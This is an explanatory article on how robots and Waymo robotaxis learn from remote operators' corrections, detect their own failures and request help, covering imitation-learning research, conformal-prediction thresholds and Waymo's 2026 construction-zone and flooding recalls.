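Waymo's cars also keep getting certain things wrong, including the construction zones that led to the freeway closures in November. A fleet can keep making such a mistake and still have an excellent average injury-crash rate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, and its cars meet a closed lane once every 50,000 miles and wrongly drive in half the time. The fleet would meet 80 closed lanes a week and enter 40. If one wrong entry in 1,000 injures someone, this fault would cause about two injury crashes a year. At Waymo's actual rate, the fleet would have about 140 a year from all causes. Fixing the fault would barely change the average, even though construction workers had been seeing cars drive into their sites almost six times a day.

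People also make mistakes in construction zones, but one driver may misread the cones where the next gets it right. Cars that run the same software tend to misread the same cones in the same way until engineers correct the fault, so one weakness can produce a series of incidents. But a successful correction reaches every car at once.

More experience doesn't always fix a fault. Waymo's cars have had trouble with stopped school buses, which are too common to be an edge case in the usual sense, as Tech Brew notes. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for the buses. He suspects that when one large network learns the whole job of driving, engineers struggle to work out which extra data will correct a recurring error. If he is right, the cars had enough examples but weren't trained on them effectively.

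A company can guard against this by measuring success separately for each important kind of situation, but the rule of three means that this takes a long time on real roads. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the imaginary fleet would have to handle 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. At 80 closures a week, that would take about nine months, and the count might have to start again with each new version of the software. Engineers could run 3,000 simulated closures much faster, provided that the software makes the same mistakes with simulated cones as with real ones.

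## Whether operators' corrections make robots need less help

Weave, Telexistence and Foundation all expect their robots to need fewer interventions as they train on recordings of earlier interventions. Each recording gives an example of how to recover from a situation the robot's own policy led to, which ordinary demonstrations rarely include. Theory and experiments both suggest that this training helps. The size of the benefit depends on the quality of the operators' corrections and on whether the robot still fails often enough to supply new ones.

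### How small errors grow

A policy that copies people learns only from the situations those people got into. Suppose a robot learns from a hundred recordings of someone carrying a cup across a table without ever tilting it. If the robot tilts the cup slightly, none of the recordings show how to level it, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong and may tilt the cup further. Engineers call this *compounding error*.

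Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast it can grow. Divide a task into T steps, and give each step a cost between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. Let ε be the chance that the policy makes a different choice from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Then

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

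T appears twice because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil every step after it. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions in a task and has a one in 10,000 chance of getting each one wrong. It has roughly a 10% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the task. If it never recovers, the mistake spoils about 500 steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps per task is about 50, within the bound of 100.

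The cost grows more slowly if the policy has a low error rate in the situations that it gets into itself. Let ε now be that error rate, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε.

To see why, suppose the policy does the first part of the task and the expert finishes it. Letting the policy do one more step adds to the cost only if it gets that step wrong, which happens with average probability ε and adds at most u. Over all T steps, the expected added cost is therefore at most uTε.

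The table compares the two bounds for an error rate of one in 10,000, assuming an expert needs at most five steps to correct a mistake.

| Steps in the task | Extra cost, errors compound (T²ε) | Extra cost, expert can recover (uTε) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 1 | Up to 0.05 |
| 1,000 | Up to 100 | Up to 0.5 |
| 2,000 | Up to 400 | Up to 1 |

The improvement depends on u being small. If a robot drops a glass and it smashes, no expert can recover. In such cases u can be as large as T, which makes the second bound no better than the first.

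To get a low error rate in the policy's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the training program fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task and gets into situations that result from its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
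4. The program adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy, which goes back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies meets the linear bound to within a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. The term ε is the error rate of the best policy the program could have chosen, judged on all the situations visited so far. The method also beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

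The proof assumes unlimited attempts in each round and a training problem with a simple bowl-like shape, which large neural networks do not have. It also assumes that the expert labels every situation, but an operator who helps for ten seconds and then moves on to another robot labels only a tiny part of the first robot's day. So although the theorem explains why corrections are more useful than additional demonstrations, a company cannot use it to predict how fast its requests for help will fall.

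### From labels to takeovers

DAgger is awkward with a physical robot because the expert has to supply the right joystick movement while the robot does something else. HG-DAgger, from 2019, lets the person take control when they judge that the robot is going wrong, and the policy then copies what they do. Other researchers used software that called a person when the policy seemed uncertain. Fleet-DAgger, which Ken Goldberg co-wrote in 2022, applied this idea to a fleet of robots that share a limited number of human supervisors. Sirius gives extra weight in training to the moments when a person was in control, but someone has to watch each robot all the time.

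Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared Sirius with their own system, ARMADA, in which software watches for failures and calls an operator. They gave each policy 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The robots then attempted the tasks in three rounds, and the researchers retrained the policies after the first and second. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA's intervention rate started higher, so it had further to fall, but ARMADA's success rate also rose more than four times as much as Sirius's.

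Much of the difference came from how the two systems deal with a failure. With ARMADA, the robot retraces its movements to a point before the failure, and a person puts the objects back. With Sirius, the operator has to continue from the failure, and even a person controlling the robot has trouble picking up a mug that has fallen on its side. Sirius barely improved the robot's performance with the mug or the towel. This fits the theory, which gives only weak guarantees when the expert cannot recover from the policy's mistakes. But ARMADA needs someone beside the robot to pick up the mug, so a remote operator could not reset the scene alone.

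Some failures remained after all the retraining. The policy often misestimated how far the mug had turned or how deep it sat in the gripper. Yu and colleagues think corrections cannot fully fix such errors, because the robot has already learned what to do with a mug but locates it incorrectly. Better cameras or touch sensors might help more.

### Learning from practice as well

Copying corrections uses only a small part of what a robot records. Physical Intelligence developed a method that also uses the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a second model that learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action that leaves the robot closer to success than expected gets a positive label, as do all human corrections, and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on all the actions and their labels,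 and engineers then prompt it to produce positive ones.

The researchers tried this on folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The robot had more than twice as many successes per hour on espresso and the harder laundry as a version that had learned each task only from demonstrations, and failures fell by about half. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

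Robots improved at some tasks without corrections. With T-shirts and shorts, they made 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds. Successes per hour rose by 50%, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. In a stricter test, the shirt's collar had to end up facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. Two rounds of 600 unaided attempts raised the success rate to 97%. The box task included corrections in 360 attempts per round, alongside 600 unaided ones. Output dropped after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second, but the results do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of the robot's own practice.

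Amin and colleagues think corrections can fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They doubt that corrections alone could fix everything, because a takeover disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and a person who steps in only occasionally cannot teach the robot to work faster.

Fleets can learn in the same way. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The robots sent recordings of their attempts, including occasional human interventions, to a central program that kept sending back an improved policy. After a few hours, a single policy averaged a 95% success rate across the eight tasks. The gains were largest on the three-to-five-minute tasks, where compounding errors do the most damage. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet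 Experience* kept improving after people stopped correcting them. Operators may therefore matter most while a robot is learning a job, and less once it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

These experiments mostly report success rates, but a company that employs operators needs to know how often they have to step in. Physical Intelligence published an intervention figure in February 2026 from its work with Weave. Including Weave's data when training the general model, instead of only when adapting it to laundry, halved the number of interventions per load and reduced missed grasps by 42%. The data may not have been mainly corrections, so the result is stronger evidence for collecting data from a robot's actual job than for any particular way of collecting it.

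General models may also make some corrections unnecessary. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one model that matches versions trained for particular tasks and can combine skills to do new ones. In one example, a robot folded laundry although nobody had recorded that type of robot doing so. A company that starts with such a model could skip the early stage in which operators correct basic mistakes.

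### Choosing which failures to correct

Corrections improve a policy most where it is weak, and its weak spots can be quite small. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time overall, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. By these figures, it failed more than half the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. An operator supervising 50 attempts from evenly spread positions would see about seven failures, compared with about 27 if all 50 started in the difficult quarter.

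Ankile and colleagues therefore had the operator start some attempts with the objects back where the policy had recently failed. The other attempts started as far as possible from any position already tried, in case there were failures nobody had found. The robots had to put a marker in a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and press a cable into two clips. Some of these movements left only about a millimetre to spare.

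The researchers also changed what the operator recorded. If a robot drops a nut and the operator picks it up, the policy learns how to pick up a dropped nut but not how to avoid dropping it. After a mistake like this, the operator finished the correction, put everything back and demonstrated the whole task from the same starting point. On the marker task, this raised the success rate after one round from 14% to 38%. After two rounds, though, the policies with and without these extra demonstrations had nearly the same success rates, at 47% and 48%.

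By the end, the full method beat HG-DAgger with evenly spread starting positions by 34 percentage points on the marker, 10 on the nut and 16 on the cable. The researchers tested the policies in 2,550 attempts from new starting positions, and the operator did not know which policy was in control. Part of the gain came from a second change, a model that selected from several movements the policy generated, so these figures do not measure the effect of choosing starting positions alone.

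While the robots were learning, robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. That success rate would help a company earn money from a robot while training it, but it does not mean that the robots could work alone. On the cable task, the final policy seated only half of the clips without help. The share of time operators spent in control generally fell from round to round, even though they deliberately chose difficult positions.

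A company could not apply the method directly in a customer's warehouse, where parcels arrive in any position. But it could use the operators' records to decide what to set up in its own laboratory. For example, if three customers' robots struggle with the same type of floppy bag, an engineer can buy a hundred of those bags for the laboratory.

### When the correction is poor

Learning from corrections works best if the operator does the right thing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how often that happens by having eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The participants, who knew how to control robots remotely, watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse whenever they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress.

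Participants tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, not when it made the bad move, so a recording that starts when they step in misses the action that caused the problem. Their own actions were often poor too. The researchers used a reference policy, which had already learned the task, to estimate how many steps from success each action left the robot. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of whole takeovers left the robot further from success than when the person stepped in.

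These figures probably somewhat understate how well the participants did. The reference policy had learned its own way of doing each task, and may have scored sensible alternatives too low, such as grasping an object from the other side. The eight participants, who used a 3D mouse in a simulator, may also not represent trained staff with better controls. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that every correction is a good example to copy.

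Teegavarapu and colleagues' method gives the policy a bonus for trying what the operator did, but the policy still learns from whether the task succeeds, so it can stop following a bad correction. They tested it on two-armed robots against another method that also used trial and error but relied on copying the corrections. Robots trained with their method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 attempts, while those trained with the other method never did. They poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for the other method, though each had only ten attempts. Operators also spent less time in control during training with the new method. In simulations with perfect corrections, however, methods that simply copied them did about as well.

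Good corrections are harder to make on humanoid robots. *ROVE* (2026), a paper from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division and three universities, describes people taking over a humanoid with many-jointed hands. The operator wears a motion-capture suit and a headset, and tries to match the robot's posture before taking control. The match is never perfect, and the operator cannot feel what the robot is touching. Even skilled operators began by hesitating or pulling the hand back.

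A policy that copies such recordings also learns to hesitate. When the researchers used HG-DAgger to train a humanoid to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster, the resulting policy did worse than one trained without corrections. They then split each takeover into an opening part, in which the operator was still adjusting, and a later part, in which the task moved forward. Training the policy to favour movements from the later part raised its success rate over three rounds from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster.

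The finding matters for companies such as 1X, whose operators control a humanoid through a headset. Recordings of their work could still be valuable, but engineers would have to sort the good movements from the bad. The finding also casts doubt on Physical Intelligence's rule of treating every correction as positive. Amin and colleagues defend that rule only by assuming that the experts' corrections are good, which is much more likely to be true for the robot arms with simple grippers that they used.

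### Paxton's objection

Chris Paxton, who answered Goldberg's estimate of the data gap, doubts that robots in service produce much useful data, however well people correct them. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, he estimates that customers demand a success rate of 97% to 99.9% or higher. Companies can reach that most easily by constraining the job, for instance by having the robot insert the same plug into the same socket all day. Engineers can cover almost every variation of such a job before the robot leaves the laboratory, so it encounters little that is new in service, and its recordings don't help much with the next job.

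To illustrate how much robots still have to learn, Paxton counts the numbers needed to describe a scene. A two-armed robot on wheels takes 18 numbers, for the position of its body, arms and grippers, and each object takes six more. If each number could have only ten values, there would be 10²⁴ possible scenes with one object and 10⁷⁸ with ten, which is close to the number of atoms in the known universe. Paxton acknowledges that only a small fraction of these scenes are useful. A robot also doesn't have to practise each one separately, since moving a cup by a centimetre rarely changes how to pick it up. The calculation therefore shows that nobody can record every scene, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a robot needs.

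Failures also become rarer as the policy improves, and current methods often need many examples of a failure to correct it. An operator who clears a fault supplies one example and then leaves, so the company never fully explores that kind of failure. Paxton gives the example of a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts, whose success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. He finds this impressive but slow.

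The same figures look better as failure rates, which fell nearly fivefold, from 9.8% to 2% of attempts. A robot attempting 480 nuts a shift would have gone from 47 failures to about ten. If failures kept falling at that rate, the robot would reach 99.9% success in another seven or eight months. It would take longer if Paxton is right about scarcity. He does not say how much of Xiaomi's improvement came from operators' corrections.

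Paxton makes an exception for driving, where a single task is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost without end. Even there, he notes, Tesla's huge store of driving data did not produce a working robotaxi by itself, and the company put people in its cars to intervene. His other exception is the home, where robots keep encountering new objects and arrangements. Weave and 1X can have an operator take over when a robot cannot do something, and Paxton expects this to solve their data problem eventually, though he calls it "an excruciating, difficult way of collecting the right data".

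For everyone else, he suggests either finding a place where robots do many different things or employing a team to invent new tasks for them to practise. He is optimistic about the long run because there will be many more robots, and their combined data could train general models if companies can share it. Physical Intelligence took a small step in this direction in October 2026, when it opened a trial service that lets companies upload their own data and adapt its models to their robots. That helps a company with few robots, but it does not by itself let one company learn from another's failures.

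### How well the objection holds up

Paxton's point about constrained jobs weakens the bridge argument less than it first appears to. If nothing new happens in a job, the robot won't need help with anything new, and the company can do without the data. The point does weaken the plan to use the data for something else. Telexistence, for example, wants to use recordings from its drinks robots to help train humanoids for shops. A robot that moves bottles onto a shelf all day may learn a lot about fallen bottles but almost nothing about mopping up after one breaks. The improvement that Physical Intelligence measured with Weave's data was in folding laundry, the job the data came from.

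A more serious problem is that failures become scarcer as robots improve, and the experiments hardly test this. Most started with policies that failed often and stopped while there were still many failures to correct. *ROVE* ended with success rates of 80.0% and 86.7%, and Wang and colleagues reached 95%. Physical Intelligence's robots reached 97% on the collar test, but by practising on their own. Most of the good evidence for corrections therefore comes from robots with success rates below the range in which Paxton says customers start to buy. The studies were also short, with two to eight tasks each, and none followed robots through a year of changing packaging or a family moving house.

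A large fleet can make up for some of the scarcity. At a 98% success rate, 100 robots that each attempt 480 tasks a day would fail 960 times a day. At 99.9%, they would fail 48 times. If those failures cluster in a few situations, as they did for Ankile and colleagues, engineers would have enough examples of each within weeks. In a heavy-tailed job, many of the 48 failures would be one of a kind, and correcting one would prevent few others. At 99.9%, a start-up with five robots would see only two or three failures a day, whether or not they cluster, so it has the most to gain from recreating them in a laboratory.

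Homes should be the best place to test whether corrections keep reducing the need for help, because new situations keep arising there. Weave's results are encouraging, but folding laundry is a far more constrained job than the general housework 1X has in mind. One comparison also cannot show whether a second batch of laundry data would halve the interventions again.

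## Whether a robot can tell when it needs help

An operator who waits for requests can help only with the failures that a robot notices. A failure is fairly easy to notice when a sensor can confirm the result, for instance when a suction cup loses its seal and the air pressure inside it changes. It is harder when the robot must judge from camera images whether a mug is about to slip. The robot's policy seldom signals trouble by itself, because a policy trained to copy people outputs a movement for whatever the cameras show, even a scene unlike anything in its training data. Engineers therefore add a *failure detector*, software that monitors the policy and scores how likely a failure is. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops and sends a request.

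### Disagreement and unfamiliar scenes

One way to get such a score is to train several policies for the same job and see whether they agree.

1. Engineers train, say, five policies on the same recordings, starting each from different random numbers.
2. While the robot works, all five policies receive the same camera images and propose a movement.
3. The detector measures how far apart the proposals are, and treats a wide spread as a sign of trouble.

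Training pushes the five policies towards the same answer where there are many recordings, but their answers can differ where there are few. For a familiar mug, the policies might aim the gripper at 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.3 cm from the edge of the table, a standard deviation of about 0.2 cm. For an odd glass jug, they might aim at 24, 27, 31, 35 and 38 cm, a standard deviation of about 5 cm.

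Policies trained on the same recordings can also share a weakness and agree on the wrong movement. Their disagreement is sometimes harmless, since a robot can often pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) compares a single policy's successive plans. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the last. The paper's detector, Sentinel, raises an alarm if the overlapping parts keep changing. This check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, so a second model checks the video for progress on the task. Together, the two checks caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

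Another approach is to measure how far a scene is from the training data. A neural network turns each training image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar scenes. The detector converts the current image the same way and measures its distance from the nearest stored lists. This needs no examples of failure, but it measures how unusual a scene looks, which may have little to do with how difficult the scene is to handle. A new tablecloth can look very unfamiliar without making the job any harder. Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign looks much like an ordinary stop sign, but the car has to behave differently.

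ARMADA, the system that outperformed Sirius at learning from corrections, detects failures by comparing the whole attempt so far with successful demonstrations. Yu and colleagues reported that the detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy across their four tasks. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also used only successful attempts. One of their best scores came from a model that uses those successes to estimate how probable the robot's current observation is.

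### Learning what failure looks like

A detector can also learn from failures directly. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language-action models like DeepMind's.

1. The robot attempts many tasks, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. At every moment, the software stores some of the numbers that the policy computes internally on the way to choosing a movement.
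3. A training program fits a small network that turns these numbers into a failure score, which should rise in attempts that go on to fail.
4. The network then runs alongside the policy on new tasks.

Gu and colleagues tested the detector on tasks it had not trained on, with three different policies, and found that it generally did better than the alternatives. They concluded that a policy's internal numbers differ between success and failure in similar ways across tasks. This is encouraging for the long tail because a detector might detect trouble in a situation it has never encountered. But the new tasks were still ordinary jobs for a robot arm, and may be less unusual than edge cases.

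Even a correct alarm can come too late. Suppose a mug starts to slip and falls two seconds later. A detector that reacts half a second after the slip leaves a second and a half. That may be enough for the robot to lower the mug, but Plus One's staff take two to five seconds to respond to a request, so the robot has to make itself safe before it asks for help. Lowering the detector's threshold would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms, because a failing attempt often looks normal at first.

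### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

A score of 0.7 is of little use until someone sets the threshold at which the robot stops. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets this threshold from past cases so that a chosen kind of error stays below a stated rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo.

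1. Engineers collect N example situations, called calibration cases, for which they know the right action.
2. In each one, a language model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. The list also includes "none of these".
3. The engineers give each case a score of 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
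4. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − q.
6. If one action remains, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and ε is 10%. The cut-off is then the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the table. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If the instruction mentions plastic and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.04, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

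The error rate follows from how the scores are ranked. If the new case is the same sort as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. So it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the right action is among those the robot kept.

The argument holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, though a poor model will leave more actions on the list and ask for help more often. In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo achieved the success rates its designers had set while asking for 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee covers the choice of action, assuming the person answers correctly, but not whether the arm carries it out properly.

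Failure detectors for learned policies use the same idea to limit a different kind of error, false alarms. Engineers run the detector on successful attempts, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that a new success has at most a 2% chance of setting off the alarm. They need at least 49 successes, and with 49 the threshold is the highest score among them. More successes give a more useful threshold because it depends less on one odd attempt.

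This procedure limits false alarms but not missed failures. To limit those, the engineers have to calibrate on failures. With 19 failures, they could set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 peak scores, and a new failure would have at most a 5% chance of staying below it, provided it resembled those 19.

### Why edge cases escape the guarantee

The ranking argument works only if the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*. If a robot is calibrated on boxes and then meets a tangled strip of paper, the assumption fails. The robot's score for the paper could fall anywhere, so the stated error rate does not apply.

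Even if the calibration cases include edge cases in the right proportion, the guarantee applies only to the average across all tasks. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tasks are edge cases and the company accepts an error rate of 5%. That allows 500 errors, so the robot could get every edge case wrong and still stay within the limit. A company can calibrate separately for each important kind of situation, such as closed lanes, but it needs enough examples of each and has to know in advance which kinds matter.

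Two extensions help when conditions change. If engineers know how much more common certain cases have become, they can give the matching calibration cases more weight, but this doesn't help with kinds of cases missing from the calibration data. The other extension continually adjusts the threshold, lowering it after a missed failure and raising it after false alarms. It can keep the average error rate close to its target over a long period if someone reports the mistakes to the software. False alarms are easy to report because an operator sees them, but missed failures are harder because the robot didn't ask anyone to look.

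### Needless requests and unnoticed failures

A detector that looks accurate can still send operators mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot does 10,000 tasks and needs help with 100. The detector catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 false alarms.

| | Needs help | Does not need help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sends a request | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Robot carries on | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
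| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Operators receive 293 requests for help, about two thirds of them unnecessary, and five failures go unnoticed. At 480 tasks per shift, that is about 14 requests per shift and one unnoticed failure every four shifts.

Improving the policy reduces this workload by much less than it reduces the need for help. If the robot needed help with only 10 of the 10,000 tasks, a 90% drop, the same detector would still wrongly flag about 200 others, so requests would fall by only 29%, to about 209. A company that expects to need fewer operators as its policy improves therefore has to improve its detector as well.

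The same arithmetic matters when interpreting a figure such as ARMADA's 95%. Researchers usually test detectors on policies that fail often. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. If half of all attempts fail, 95% of its requests for help are justified, but if only one attempt in 100 fails, that share drops to 16%.

The company can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more failures. Suppose a higher threshold halves the false alarms to 99 but catches only 85 of the 100 failures. Operators would get 109 fewer requests, saving about 18 minutes if each takes ten seconds, but ten more failures would go unnoticed. The change is worthwhile only if an unnoticed failure does less damage than about 109 seconds of an operator's time is worth. That may be true when a parcel lands in the wrong bin, since someone can pick it out later, but not when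 a car fails in a construction zone.

False alarms also disrupt some robots more than others. A parcel arm usually stands still until an operator replies, whereas Waymo cars can often keep driving and resolve the question themselves. Many of their requests may therefore be unnecessary without doing much harm, unless they all arrive at once, as they did when San Francisco's traffic lights lost power.

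### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo reported these incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The closures were planned, but the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet recognised and responded to closures.

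On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, bringing the total to 13. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company then paused freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026).

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was largely a software update, since Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, prioritized those zones over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

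The date Waymo returned to freeways is less clear. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) described rides returning gradually from late July. Both could be correct if the cars first drove on freeways without paying passengers.

The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall filing 26E086 listed eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the last three came just after a 6 November update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three Highway 101 entries that California's Department of Motor Vehicles dates to 5 November may be among the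 eight, or may be the three that Waymo dates to 9 November.

On Highway 280, another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were running a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan was confused on first meeting one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. A robot with a good detector should do the same, recognising that something unusual is happening and taking the cautious option even if it doesn't fully understand the situation.

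California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, and the Department of Motor Vehicles announced it on 17 November. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to freeways, Paoletto reported.

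Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The cars are staying off freeways in the meantime.

These failures were rare. Waymo said in May that its cars safely drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May. There were 13 known wrong entries in that period, or about one in 29,000. The failure rate on freeways must have been higher, since many of those zones were presumably on city streets.

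Five of the entries also happened on one day and seven on another. If several cars drove into the same closure, Waymo could have used a prompt report of the first entry to warn the others, even if none of the cars could recognise the cones. But Waymo's operators do not monitor particular cars, so the first report would have to come from the car, a passenger or someone on the road.

### Whether the cars asked for help

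Waymo did not state in its spring filing on construction zones whether any of the 13 cars requested help. Press accounts of filing 26E086 and of the California order also leave this unclear for the autumn entries.

The causes provide some indirect evidence. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so presumably nothing triggered a request for help. Some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the construction zone but ranked another hazard as more urgent. In that case, the software had the information it needed to request help, and the fault lay in how it ranked the hazards.

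There is one hint that an operator was involved. In May, a passenger, Elliot Slade, posted that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and sped past construction trucks while police chased it. According to SFist, a second video from Slade showed that a remote operator had taken over before this happened. This is unconfirmed and seems to conflict with Waymo's position that its operators do not drive the cars. The operator might have given the car advice or only spoken to the passengers. If the operator did advise the car, bad advice may have contributed to the failure.

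As part of the June remedy, Waymo made "more Remote Assistance capability" available when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This suggests operators previously had fewer ways to help a car that was already inside one, but it doesn't show whether any operator tried to help. Waymo's logs should record whether each car sent a request and when an operator replied. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many of the 24 entries were failures to notice a problem rather than failures to respond to one.

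### Noticing a danger and driving on

A robot can detect a hazard and still fail to respond safely. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, yet the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and recalled 3,791 vehicles. Again, the company did not say whether the car had asked for help. A car that detects water it may not be able to cross should stop, whether or not an operator is free.

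Waymo first responded by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In May, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars entering flooded areas. This is a sensible precaution while the cars' own response to flooding is unreliable, but passengers lose the service when the weather is bad.

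The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update by 6 November. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when it loses sight of the person directing traffic. It is usually safest to wait and request help, because an officer who disappears behind a lorry has probably not left the junction.

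Engineers can write rules for cues like these, so that a car always requests help when it sees deep water or loses sight of an officer. A rule for construction zones would take relatively little operator time. If Waymo's cars asked about all 10,000 zones they pass each day, and each request took an operator 30 seconds, the work would fill about ten eight-hour shifts for a fleet of more than 4,000 cars. A car would have to ask early or slow down, since at 65 mph it covers about 145 metres in five seconds. But the rule would not have helped the cars in Phoenix, because a car has to recognise a closure before it can ask about it.

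## Whether remote operators can give sound help in time

A request for help is useful only if the person who answers understands the scene and replies before it changes. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern about people who supervised automatic machinery, mainly in industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part.

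Bainbridge expected such operators to struggle for several reasons. People who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill. People also can't watch a screen closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Someone who suddenly has to take over also needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a robotaxi operator has a few seconds.

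Some evidence suggests that remote operators' work is changing in the way Bainbridge described. Samuel Wempe, a policy director at Motional, wrote in the company's letter to Senator Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the software got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. The total number of interactions may have fallen too, but the easiest questions seem to be disappearing first.

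### Joining a scene midway

A driver at the wheel has usually watched a situation develop. When a school bus stops ahead, for example, the driver may have seen it slow down and flash its amber lights before the red ones came on. A remote operator who connects after the car has stopped may have missed all of this.

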